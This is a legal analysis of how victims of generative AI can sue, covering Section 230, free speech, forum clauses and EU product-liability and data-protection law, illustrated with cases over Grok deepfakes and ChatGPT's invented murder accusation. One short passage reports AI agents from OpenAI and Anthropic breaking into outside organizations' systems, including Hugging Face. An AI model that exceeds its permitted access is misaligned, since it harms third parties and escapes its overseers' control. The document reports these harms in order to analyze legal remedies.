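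Seeborg also rejected Meta's argument that it could not have known about the fraud because software, not people, had reviewed the advertisements. He reasoned that Meta had chosen to use software and could not plead ignorance because of that choice. A judge who agreed would probably give little weight to an argument by Google that no human wrote the accusations against Robert Starbuck. But Rebecca Tushnet objects that Seeborg treated general knowledge of scams as knowledge of a particular one. She argues that this punishes a company for automated review when the realistic alternative is no review.

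The plaintiffs lost anyway. A federal statute bars most state-law class actions that allege false statements in connection with buying securities. Meta argued that if it had helped write the advertisements, the case was about its own false statements, and Seeborg dismissed the case in June. According to *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, on Eric Goldman's blog, another judge dismissed two similar cases on the same ground in July. The securities statute doesn't block someone from suing over a nude picture or a shooting, but she faces a similar problem, because the more firmly she argues that the output is the company's own, the easier it is for the company to call it protected speech.

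On the day of his first ruling in *Bouck*, Seeborg granted Meta immunity in *Suddeth v. Meta*, another case about stock scams. These plaintiffs blamed the algorithms that spread the advertisements. In Seeborg's view, the wrong was the decision to use the plaintiffs' likenesses and pretend that they endorsed the investments, and the scammers alone had made that decision. Meta's algorithms would have promoted any advertisement in the same way.

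Another court might have ruled differently on the algorithms. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that a platform's recommendations are its own expression, so Section 230 does not cover them. In California, though, a victim should allege that the company's system made the picture, not only that it helped spread it.

### Whether a model only reworks what others wrote

The best argument for immunity is that a language model derives everything it produces from text that other people wrote, and produces nothing until a user asks. Search engines also rework other people's text, and courts have protected them. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google's search results ran a man's name together with the words "indecency with a child" because a website that summarizes Texas court decisions listed his unrelated case just after one about that crime. The Sixth Circuit held that Google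 was immune, since shortening and arranging the text did not make Google its author. On this view, a chatbot that summarizes a false news story is passing on somebody else's falsehood.

The argument fits images even better. The user chooses the victim, often supplies her photograph, and asks the model to remove her clothes. Because everything that makes the image unlawful came from the user, the company can say that its model contributed no more than a paintbrush would.

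Claimants can reply that a model generates information that did not exist before. The words in O'Kroley's search result were already on the case-summary website, but no website had accused Mark Walters of embezzling money. With a deepfake, the harmful information is the finished picture, which the user described but did not provide. The user may be liable too, but the company still created the picture "in part". Justice Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI-generated text would fall outside Section 230, and Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the statute, have said the same, though none of them was deciding a case on the point.

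The argument that Section 230 does not protect an AI company is convincing when the model adds the unlawful element itself. It is much weaker if a user types a false accusation and asks only for better grammar, or if a chatbot accurately quotes a defamatory page. Goldman reads *Bouck* roughly this way, with new material falling outside the immunity and verbatim copies possibly falling within it. The companies seem to recognize the difficulty of claiming the immunity, since neither OpenAI in Walters's case nor the maker of Character.AI in Megan Garcia's relied on Section 230. No appeals court appears to have settled the question.

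Section 230 is most likely to block claims by people whom an AI system depicts, because the user usually chooses them as targets and any platform that merely hosts the picture keeps its ordinary immunity. Baldocchi, in *Defective by Design*, writes that courts have usually limited victims of sexual deepfakes to suing the individual offender. Someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal can answer this defence more easily if the chatbot made up the crime.

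In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed Section 230 immunity whenever the conduct behind a claim involved a service's use or provision of generative AI. The wording was broad enough that a website might have lost immunity for a user's post because the site had used AI to translate it. Hawley tried to pass the bill that December without a formal vote, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, and it lapsed in January 2025.

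Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced a more drastic bill in December 2025 that would repeal Section 230 after two years. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. No exclusion for generative AI from Section 230 appears to have become law.

### The First Amendment

The First Amendment restrains only the government, but since *New York Times v. Sullivan* the Supreme Court has treated a damages award for speech as an act of government. A company that cannot use Section 230, because it created the output, can therefore argue that the First Amendment protects the output. In California it can do so at the start of the case, through a special motion against lawsuits that target speech. A plaintiff who loses that motion usually has to pay the company's legal fees.

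A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so a company that raises a free-speech defence must rely on someone else's rights. It could point to the speech of its own staff, who chose the training data and wrote the rules for the model's behavior. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of which posts to show as expression, though Justice Barrett doubted that this would hold if the platform left the choice to an AI system. The company could instead point to the speech of the user, who may be using the tool to make a joke or an argument. Or it could rely on the public's right to receive information, which does not require a human author.

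The safest free speech defense for an AI company is probably to assert its users' rights, because calling the output its own expression undermines any Section 230 defense. The judge in Garcia's case let the app's maker raise its users' rights, but she was not prepared at that stage to call the chatbots' words speech.

Even if an output is speech, how much protection it gets depends on what kind of speech it is.

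**Fabricated images.** The First Amendment does not protect child sexual abuse material. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on entirely virtual images but left in place a separate ban on altered pictures of identifiable children. Suits over images of minors are therefore fairly safe from a First Amendment defense.

Adults have no such clear exception. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's highest court upheld a law against sharing genuine intimate images because the law protected privacy. A fake reveals nothing private, so a state defending a law against fakes would have to rely more on the harm to the victim's dignity and reputation.

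xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban may produce the first appellate answer. Besides calling the ban overbroad, the company attacks it as a restriction based on content, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Courts usually uphold such a restriction only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), which has no sympathy for nudification apps, also argues that the law is not narrowly tailored. Even if xAI wins, laws limited to publishing a fake might survive, because Minnesota's ban also covers images that nobody but the user sees.

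Courts have generally protected publishers from claims over dangerous information in their books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia, and the Ninth Circuit refused to let them sue its publisher. The main exception is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which the Fourth Circuit let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract murderers that the killer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals.

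OpenAI will say it had no such intention toward the Florida State University gunman. The plaintiffs can answer that ChatGPT was answering one man's questions about his own plans, whereas an encyclopedia gives every reader the same text. No court has said whether that difference is enough.

Plaintiffs are in a safer position if they object to the features around the advice instead of the advice itself. The Tumbler Ridge families are in an even stronger position because part of their claim is that OpenAI failed to call the police, and a court can decide that part without penalizing anything ChatGPT wrote.

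The Supreme Court already protects free speech in defamation cases by requiring plaintiffs to prove fault, so the First Amendment adds little to the arguments Google has made against Starbuck's claim. A ruling that chatbot output is not speech could even help plaintiffs like him, because the company might then lose the benefit of the actual malice rule.

This defence therefore most threatens claims by people whom a user has attacked, particularly if those claims depend on what the chatbot told the user. These people can't rely on the settled compromise of defamation law or on a statute written for their injury.

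### Terms of service

A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, so a victim without an account can usually ignore a company's terms. But Grok altered photographs that people had posted on X, and posting there requires an account. Since November 2024, X's terms have required users to sue in Texas. TLBlog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* notes that the courts X chose are far from its headquarters in Bastrop.

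A clause that chooses which court hears a dispute can change the judges, the governing law and the cost of continuing, which may be enough to make a victim give up, even though it does not decide whether the claim is good. Some clauses instead require arbitration, a private hearing in which an arbitrator replaces the judge and jury. According to X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), since October 9, 2026 any dispute that X's chosen courts cannot hear goes to arbitration.

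People who use Grok through its own website or app agree to a separate contract. The company behind it, formerly xAI and now part of SpaceX, currently calls itself SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) cover disputes over content made by the person suing "or others", including disputes already in progress. Several provisions would matter to a victim:

- **Orders.** If the Texas clause fails, the dispute goes to an arbitrator who cannot grant an injunction, so she could win money but not an order to delete the picture.
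- **Time.** She has one year to bring a federal claim. Section 2255, the federal statute for people depicted as children, has no time limit at all.
- **Money.** The company owes at most what she has paid it or $100, whichever is greater, unless it was grossly negligent or acted willfully. Someone who had paid for six months of a $30 subscription could recover $180, compared with $150,000 under section 2255.
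- **Company.** She gives up the right to join a class action.

Since 2022, a federal statute has let people who allege sexual harassment reject arbitration clauses and class-action waivers that they accepted before the dispute arose. Whether a sexual deepfake counts as harassment under that statute is an open question, and the statute does not cancel a clause that only specifies a court in Texas.

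SpaceXSI's power to change its terms may also count against it. In August 2026 the Fourth Circuit held in *Trimble v. Entrata* that a rent-payment service could not enforce its arbitration clause because it had reserved the right to change the terms at any time without telling users. SpaceXSI also reserves the right to change its terms and treats continued use as acceptance.

### *St. Clair v. X.AI*

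Ashley St. Clair's case shows how quickly a company can use these terms. St. Clair, a writer and political strategist, alleges that Grok produced sexualized images of her, including some that showed her as a minor. According to Newsday, X first told her that the images did not break its rules and later promised not to allow more. She says X then took away her paid subscription, verification mark and income from the account, and that degrading images of her kept appearing.

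On January 15, 2026, St. Clair sued xAI in a New York state court for emotional distress and other wrongs, and asked for an immediate order to stop further images. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, called Grok a public nuisance and a product that is not reasonably safe. The same day, xAI moved the case to federal court in Manhattan and sued St. Clair in Texas for damages, claiming that she broke her user agreement by filing in New York. Goldberg said she had never seen a defendant do this.

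St. Clair argues that the terms are irrelevant because she is suing over images that others made of her, not over her own use of X, according to *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk's ex* (Nolan, 2026). In ordinary speech she is plainly right, but companies write these clauses to cover far more than a user's own activity. The Supreme Court also held in *Atlantic Marine v. U.S. District Court* (2013) that federal judges should enforce a valid choice-of-court clause in all but exceptional cases, and should give no weight to the plaintiff's preference.

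The Manhattan judge refused St. Clair an emergency order within days and asked why the case should not go to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). He later ordered the transfer, and she asked the Second Circuit to intervene. The venue was still in dispute in July, almost six months after she sued, when the judge declined to keep the case in New York while her request was pending. He found that she had not shown she was likely to succeed in the Second Circuit (Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026)).

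xAI's suit against her continued separately before Judge Reed O'Connor, whom Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* lists as the judge. Nolan reports that O'Connor has handled several cases involving X and has owned stock in Tesla, Musk's car company. In April St. Clair asked him to throw the suit out as "jurisdictional bullying", according to Curley (2026), in *XAI's Suit Is 'Jurisdictional Bullying,' Musk Child's Mom Says*. Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports that the company asked him to keep it alive. No court appears to have ruled on whether her claims over the images are sound.

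### Why *Doe v. X.AI* stayed in California

xAI tried the same move against Jane Doe and her fellow plaintiffs. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* sets out both sides' arguments. The company said that the three plaintiffs who use X had each clicked "Got it" twice on notices about new terms and had kept using their accounts until June. It added that three judges in the same district had already enforced the Texas clause.

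The plaintiffs answered that xAI had produced no images of their sign-up screens. The New Jersey man had opened his account in March 2009, when X's terms did not bind users to later changes. South Carolina Roe, whose father allegedly used Grok to alter pictures of her, had a simpler answer because nobody alleges that she uses X. In September 2026, the court refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, Law360 reported.

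The earlier rulings for X are weaker precedents than their number suggests. In *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp* (2026), on Counsel Stack, the judge sent the case to Texas after the plaintiff filed no opposition. But the Texas clause could still cause trouble for Doe if she asks to represent everyone whom Grok depicted, because xAI can argue that many of those people accepted X's terms in ways that she did not.

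Users of Grok's own site have defeated its terms by showing that the notice of them was too hard to see. In *Skaggs v. X.ai*, decided in August 2026, the sign-up page put the notice in small gray type below a line for people who already had accounts. The judge reasoned that a new user would stop reading at that line, according to *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* on Eric Goldman's blog. In October another California judge refused to send a dispute over subscription charges to arbitration, again because the notice was too hard to see (Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026)). Goldman thinks the company could easily fix the page, so later users may not be able to make this argument.

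Terms of service are a bigger obstacle for people whom an AI system depicts than for other claimants, because the picture that a user alters often comes from the victim's own account on the same platform. Someone shot by a ChatGPT user may also have a ChatGPT account, but a court is less likely to find that she agreed to arbitrate a claim over a shooting when she signed up for help with her email. In 2024 Disney argued that a widower had to arbitrate his claim over his wife's fatal allergic reaction at a restaurant in its Florida resort, partly because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service. Disney dropped the argument after a public outcry, so no judge ruled on it.

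## Claims under European and British law

European law gives AI companies fewer ways to end a case early than American law does. It protects websites that host other people's material less completely than Section 230 does, and a new European Union (EU) product liability law stops companies from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. That law also treats software as a product, which American courts are still debating. It mainly helps people with bodily or psychological injuries. People whom an AI system depicts or falsely accuses will usually do better with data protection law, which protects the person the data describe, whoever owns the photograph or text.

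### The revised Product Liability Directive

An EU directive binds companies only through the national laws that member states must pass to implement it. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985 and makes the manufacturer of a defective product strictly liable for the damage it causes. It covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. In May, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from December 9.

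Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software. The best-known chatbots have been on sale in Europe for years, so the date could matter a lot. But a product counts as new once its maker has substantially modified it, which can happen through an update or an AI system's continued learning. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must make the product more dangerous or dangerous in a different way. Putting a much more capable model behind an old chatbot might meet that test.

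Software is a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. But "information" is not a product, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's answers about weapons are only information, much as American defendants compare a chatbot to a book. However, under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior is liable for the harm that behavior causes. A claimant would therefore probably do better to object to how the system is designed and behaves, as Megan Garcia's lawyers did in Florida, than to the content of one answer.

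The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds an app on a model supplied this way, the victim can sue the company for defects in the model as well as in the app.

### Who can claim, and for which damage

Any natural person (a human being, not a company) can claim for damage from a defective product. A bystander therefore has the same right as a subscriber, whereas in California a court had to extend the rule to bystanders, in *Elmore*. Wolf River Electric, the solar installer that is suing Google in Minnesota, would have no claim because it is a company. Heirs and insurers can take over an injured person's claim, and national law decides whether relatives can recover for their own losses.

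Only three kinds of damage count:

- death or personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health";
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- the destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses professionally.

Psychological harm qualifies if it affects the person's general state of health and could require therapy or treatment. Humiliation and anger are not enough without a diagnosis, so Jane Doe would probably recover nothing for her distress and lost pay over the photograph Grok altered. Someone diagnosed with depression caused by a deepfake could claim for treatment and lost income, which is more than American strict liability usually offers for a purely psychological injury.

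Privacy infringements, discrimination and purely financial losses do not by themselves create liability under the directive. Neither does harm to reputation, because the directive's list of damage is closed and does not mention it. A man who loses his job because a chatbot called him a murderer therefore needs another legal basis for his claim, unless he can also prove a medical injury.

### Evidence and presumptions

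The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a disclaimer that an AI system makes mistakes does little to protect the company from liability.

Many European courts have no equivalent of American discovery. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can have the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. Unlike an American plaintiff, she needs some evidence before she can see the company's records, though the police file on a shooting may provide it. The judge must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets, but the company may have to compile scattered records into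 a new document and explain technical evidence in terms the court can follow. In a chatbot case, disclosure could cover safety tests, filter settings and the attacker's conversations.

The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. Once a defect is established, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and says that the claimant need not explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

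These rules give limited help in a shooting case. Judges rely mainly on similar cases to decide what a defect "typically" causes, and there are few comparable shootings. The obvious-malfunction rule is based on lawful human behavior, which does not include planning a murder. The company can also argue that the difficulty of proof comes from the gunman's mind, not the technology, so the lighter standard for complex products should not apply. The claimant's best answer is probably that nobody can tell how much the chatbot influenced him without understanding how it adapted its answers to him over months.

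### When someone else shares the blame

The rules on shared responsibility favor victims. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect all of it from any one of them. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as most leading AI companies are, the victim can also sue its importer or authorized representative inside the EU. Another person's act does not reduce what the company owes. The preamble's example is a hacker who exploits a weakness in a product. The same rule arguably applies when a user uses a badly designed chatbot to commit violence, though the victim still has to show that the defect contributed to the attack.

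In the earlier example of a $1 million injury, some American victims would collect only $300,000 from the developer. If the directive applied and the chatbot was defective, the developer would owe the full $400,000 for medical bills and lost earnings. It would owe the $600,000 for pain and distress only to the extent that national law compensates such losses, and European courts generally award much less for them than American courts do. A court could also reduce the total if the victim had been careless.

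Contracts cannot cap the liability, so the $100 limit in SpaceXSI's terms would not limit an injured person's claim. The company's main defense is that the most advanced scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. AI companies may well use it, since even their researchers cannot fully predict how a new model will behave. But the defense depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a company cannot use it just because it did not test. A company also cannot argue that the defect appeared only after release if the defect came from software it still controls.

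### Progress in the member states

An injured person generally cannot enforce a directive against a company until her country has put it into national law, and many governments are late for the deadline of December 9, 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. The German parliament passed its law in early October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), by the Austrian entrepreneur Alex Januschewsky, notes that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4.

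If a country is late in implementing the directive, its judges must still read existing national law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. Since *Francovich v. Italy* (1991), people have also been able to claim compensation from a state for losses caused by its failure to implement a directive, but suing a government after failing to recover from a chatbot company would take years.

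The national laws will also differ. According to the law firm Covington (2025), the Dutch draft does not expressly require a doctor to have recognized a psychological injury, which could help people distressed by deepfakes. Finland's draft leaves out the defense for defects that could not have been discovered, which at least nine countries keep. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden also propose an easier test for deciding when proof is too difficult. The directive generally forbids countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules, so companies may challenge the wording of that test.

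Northern Ireland must adopt the directive too, according to *Transposition Time* by the law firm CMS. Great Britain keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the old directive and does not mention software, so a shooting victim in London may have to prove negligence.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for injuries that product liability leaves out. It would have covered any damage that national law recognizes, including discrimination and harm to privacy, and both companies and individuals could have used it. It would not have created a new claim. Victims would still have had to prove that somebody was at fault, but the directive would have made this easier.

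Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that sorts job applications, to disclose evidence about the system. If the defendant refused, the court would have presumed that it had broken its duty of care. If the claimant proved a breach of a duty meant to prevent her kind of harm, and the breach had probably influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output. She would still have had to prove that the output harmed her. For systems outside the high-risk category, which would include most chatbots, the court would have made this second presumption only if it thought the link between breach and output excessively difficult to prove.

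The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, connects the withdrawal with a wider drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. In October 2026, the parties that support the Commission's president argued over it again in the European Parliament. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger, who has to pay for the damage. Arba Kokalari of the center-right replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, was already a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, who heads the Commission's technology policy, also thinks the Act is enough to deal with autonomous AI agents, according to Jahangir (2026),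 in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies but gives an injured person no claim for damages. It may help that person indirectly, since a breach of its safety requirements could lead a court to presume a defect under the Product Liability Directive. The directive does not cover damage to reputation, invasion of privacy or discrimination.

Van Sparrentak wants new rules to cover testing and development as well. The subject became urgent after reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the systems of outside organizations. Stanciuc describes a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The Product Liability Directive has a gap for testing and development, because a company is not liable if it proves that it had not yet placed the product on the market or put it into service.

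### Compensation under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies directly in every EU member state, protects any living person who is or could be identified from a piece of information, such as a photograph. The person doesn't have to own the photograph, have an account with the company using it, or live near that company. The organization that decides why and how to use the data, called the controller, must have a legal basis for using it, must keep it accurate, and must normally answer requests to see, correct or delete it.

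Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers material or non-material damage from a breach of the regulation can claim compensation from the controller. The controller avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the damage. If several controllers were involved in the same processing, each can be liable for the full amount. The claimant can also sue in the member state where she lives, whereas X's terms would require her to sue in Texas.

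The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, explained what counts as damage in *Österreichische Post* (2023). Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to guess people's political sympathies. A man it linked to a particular party felt exposed and upset and claimed €1,000. The court held that a breach alone does not justify compensation, but that the harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. The company had not passed the guess on to anyone, so the man's position resembles that of the 6,332 people whom the American court turned away in *TransUnion*. The European court, however, still allowed him to prove that he had suffered harm.

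Awards tend to be small. Germany's highest civil court suggested in 2024 that €100 might be appropriate for someone who had merely lost control of scraped Facebook data. A person who can prove severe distress or a lost job can ask for much more, but the award can only compensate her, not punish the company.

### False chatbot answers and the noyb complaints

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, it answered that he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children* adds that the story included true details, such as the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town, which made it easier to believe. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained on his behalf to the data protection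 authority in Norway, which follows the GDPR although it is outside the EU.

The complaint relies on the duty to keep personal data accurate. Holmen fears that others could read the story and believe it, but unlike an American defamation plaintiff, he does not need to find such a reader. He also does not have to show what OpenAI knew. A regulator can order a company to change its practices and can fine it, as noyb asked the Norwegian authority to do, but Holmen would not receive the fine. To get money, he would have to sue under Article 82.

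ChatGPT now searches the internet when someone asks about a person, and it no longer calls Holmen a murderer, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations*. The group argues that the false data may remain in the model and that only retraining could remove them for certain. Its argument is doubtful, because the model may never have stored the accusation and can generate such a story from Holmen's name and common patterns in crime reports. A rule requiring accurate data fits this case best if regulators apply it to ChatGPT's answers, which clearly contain information about him. European regulators decided in December 2024 that whether a model itself contains personal data must be decided case by case.

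heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes this as noyb's second complaint against OpenAI. The first, from 2024, was about a public figure's date of birth. A wrong birthday breaches the accuracy principle just as a false murder conviction does, which shows how broad the duty is compared with defamation. It would make far less difference to an award of damages.

### *Russmedia* and false advertisements

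In August 2018 an anonymous user of publi24.ro, a Romanian classifieds site, posted an advertisement that falsely offered a woman's sexual services. According to SCL's *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads* (2025), it included her photographs and telephone number. She sued Russmedia, which runs the site. Agence Europe's *CJEU rules that an advertising website can be held responsible* reports that she won at first, but lost on appeal because the Romanian court thought the company merely hosted what its users wrote. An American court would very probably also have ruled for the company, under Section 230.

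In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided otherwise, holding in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) that the operator is itself responsible for personal data in the advertisements on its site. Before publishing, it must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, and check that the advertiser is the person shown or has her explicit consent. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the operator was a controller because it used the advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and that the EU's exemptions for hosting services do not remove liability under the GDPR. *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025) treats the ruling as a case about the use of a person's image without consent, a description that would also fit a deepfake victim's case.

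How far the ruling reaches is uncertain. An analysis on LexBlog warns against drawing general rules from a severe breach of privacy on one marketplace. A social network could argue that it cannot check hundreds of millions of posts a day in advance. That argument is much weaker for a company whose own system made the picture, because the company isn't hosting someone else's post. Such a company may reply that an invented body reveals nothing about a real woman's sex life. But the court had already held in a 2023 case against Meta that sensitive information keeps its special protection whether or not it is correct, and the accusation of prostitution harmed the Romanian woman precisely because it was false.

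### Jess Asato's claim against xAI

Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, sued xAI at the High Court in London in June 2026. Computer Weekly calls her suit the first claim under English law over the generation of deepfakes. Gadget Review's *UK Lawmaker Sues Musk’s xAI Over Grok Deepfake Bikini Images* reports that Grok produced sexualized images of her, including one of her in a bikini, after she publicly criticized it. A Dutch court has also ruled on Grok's images, but an organization brought that suit.

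According to Slaughter and May's *Who answers for AI?*, the UK lawmaker suing xAI relies on the Data Protection Act 2018 and the tort of misuse of private information, and asks for damages, a declaration that xAI acted unlawfully and an order to prevent a repetition. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports that she set out her case in full in July and asked the court to bar Grok from making sexualized images of her. She wants lasting technical measures, and according to PYMNTS she blames Grok's design and training as well as the users who typed the requests.

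Neither ground requires nudity, so she avoids the dispute over bikinis that limits the American statutes. Her lawyer, Ravi Naik, says the central question is whether an image made to look like her is legally an image "of" her. Gadget Review reports that xAI contests this. She seems to have the better argument on data protection, since a picture with her recognizable face, made in response to her name, is information about an identifiable person even if most of it is invented. xAI might argue that the user, not the company, controlled that use of her data. *Russmedia* would help her answer that argument, but it does not bind British courts because it was decided after the United Kingdom left the EU.

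A claim for misuse of private information is less certain to succeed. An English court asks whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy and then weighs it against freedom of expression. xAI can argue that a fabricated picture reveals nothing private. But the Court of Appeal held in *McKennitt v. Ash* (2006) that a claim can succeed even if the private information is untrue, and a judge may think that a woman's control over sexual images of herself deserves protection whether or not they are real. The High Court does not appear to have ruled on this question yet.

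If Asato wins, people in Britain who learn about such images and are distressed by them could bring similar claims, but those who never learn of them could not. The Supreme Court held in *Lloyd v. Google* (2021), under an earlier data protection act, that a person must prove financial damage or distress and cannot recover compensation merely for losing control of her data.

### Denmark's draft right over imitations

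Denmark's government wants its copyright law to protect a person's likeness, even though the person depicted has created nothing. Under the draft that the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes, nobody could make a digital imitation of a person available without that person's consent. The right would last for 50 years after the person's death. Caricature, satire, parody and pastiche would in principle remain lawful.

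The draft mainly aims to get imitations removed. By making them unlawful in Denmark, it would let people use the complaint procedures of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on how platforms handle illegal content. People depicted could then seek removal of content they do not own, as Cindy Lee Garcia tried to do when she sent YouTube copyright notices over a film. The government expected the law to take effect in July 2026, but the EU's IP Helpdesk (2026) still called the rules "proposed" on June 1, so the date may have slipped.

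### Three claimants in Europe

The rules apply quite differently to a person shown in a sexual deepfake, a person whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal, and a person shot by a chatbot's user. The table assumes that the Product Liability Directive and the Danish draft are in force where the claimant lives.

| Rule | Person in a sexual deepfake | Person falsely called a criminal | Person shot by a chatbot's user |
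|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Only with a medically recognized injury | Only with a medically recognized injury | Yes, if a defect helped cause the shooting |
| GDPR or British data protection law | Yes, with proof of distress or loss | Yes, with proof of distress or loss | Rarely |
| English misuse of private information | Probably, but untested for AI images | Sometimes; defamation usually fits better | No |
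| Danish draft | Yes, once someone makes the image available | Only if the system imitates their face or voice | No |

Data protection law offers the best of these claims for the 80 women in the earlier example, whose images stayed in users' accounts. They would not need to show that the images reached an audience, as the Danish draft requires, or that they had a diagnosis. Each woman would need to know about the image of her and to have suffered real distress on discovering it.

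The man falsely called a criminal has the best chance of a full remedy if he combines a GDPR claim with one under national defamation law. Under the GDPR, he does not have to find people who read the accusation or prove what the company knew. Under defamation law, he can get a quick order against repeating the accusation, like the one the Munich publishers obtained, and the compensation for lost work is usually better.

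The person who was shot gains most from the directive. She does not have to prove that OpenAI was careless or owed her a duty of care, which are the hardest parts of the American cases. But the directive covers products, not a company's decisions about what to tell the police, so the Tumbler Ridge families' main complaint would still be a negligence claim under national law. If the gunman discussed her by name, she can also use the GDPR to collect evidence by asking OpenAI for the data it holds about her, though it may withhold parts to protect his privacy.

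## Suits by governments and organisations

Many people harmed by an AI system will never bring any of these claims. The 80 women in the earlier example may not know that the pictures exist. Other victims fear that a lawsuit will draw attention to the images, or have accepted terms that require them to sue in a distant court. Some would probably win too little to justify a case. A government or an organisation can sometimes sue instead and ask for a court order that changes how the system works, but the victims rarely get any money.

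### *Offlimits v. X.AI*

Offlimits is a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that complaints to the foundation surged after Grok's image editing reached X, and that it thought regulators were moving too slowly. On February 4, 2026, it demanded that the companies behind Grok and X stop Grok from undressing people in images without their consent and from making child sexual abuse material. It got no reply, so it began summary proceedings, a Dutch procedure for urgent cases, against xAI, X Corp. and X's Irish subsidiary, which runs the platform in the EU. The Amsterdam district court heard the case on March 12 and ruled on March 26 (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026).

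The judge first had to decide whether Offlimits, a foundation, could bring the case. Article 3:305a of the Dutch Civil Code lets a foundation sue to protect the similar interests of other people, if its founding documents commit it to those interests and it can represent them properly. A foundation must usually meet a long list of conditions, but a lighter test applies to cases with an idealistic purpose. The judge used the lighter test, partly because Offlimits had not asked for damages. Under that test, Offlimits did not have to name any victims or show how many people supported it. The companies objected that Offlimits had not tried hard enough to negotiate. The judge rejected this because the companies had ignored its first letter and it had accepted their later invitation to meet.

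Before 2020, organizations could use Dutch collective actions only to seek an order, a ban or a declaration, according to an evaluation of the law by Rijnhout, Arons and colleagues (2025). They can now claim damages too. But van Doorn (2024), in *Drie-en-een-half jaar collectieve (schadevergoedings)acties*, found that in the law's first three and a half years, its main users were interest groups seeking something other than damages.

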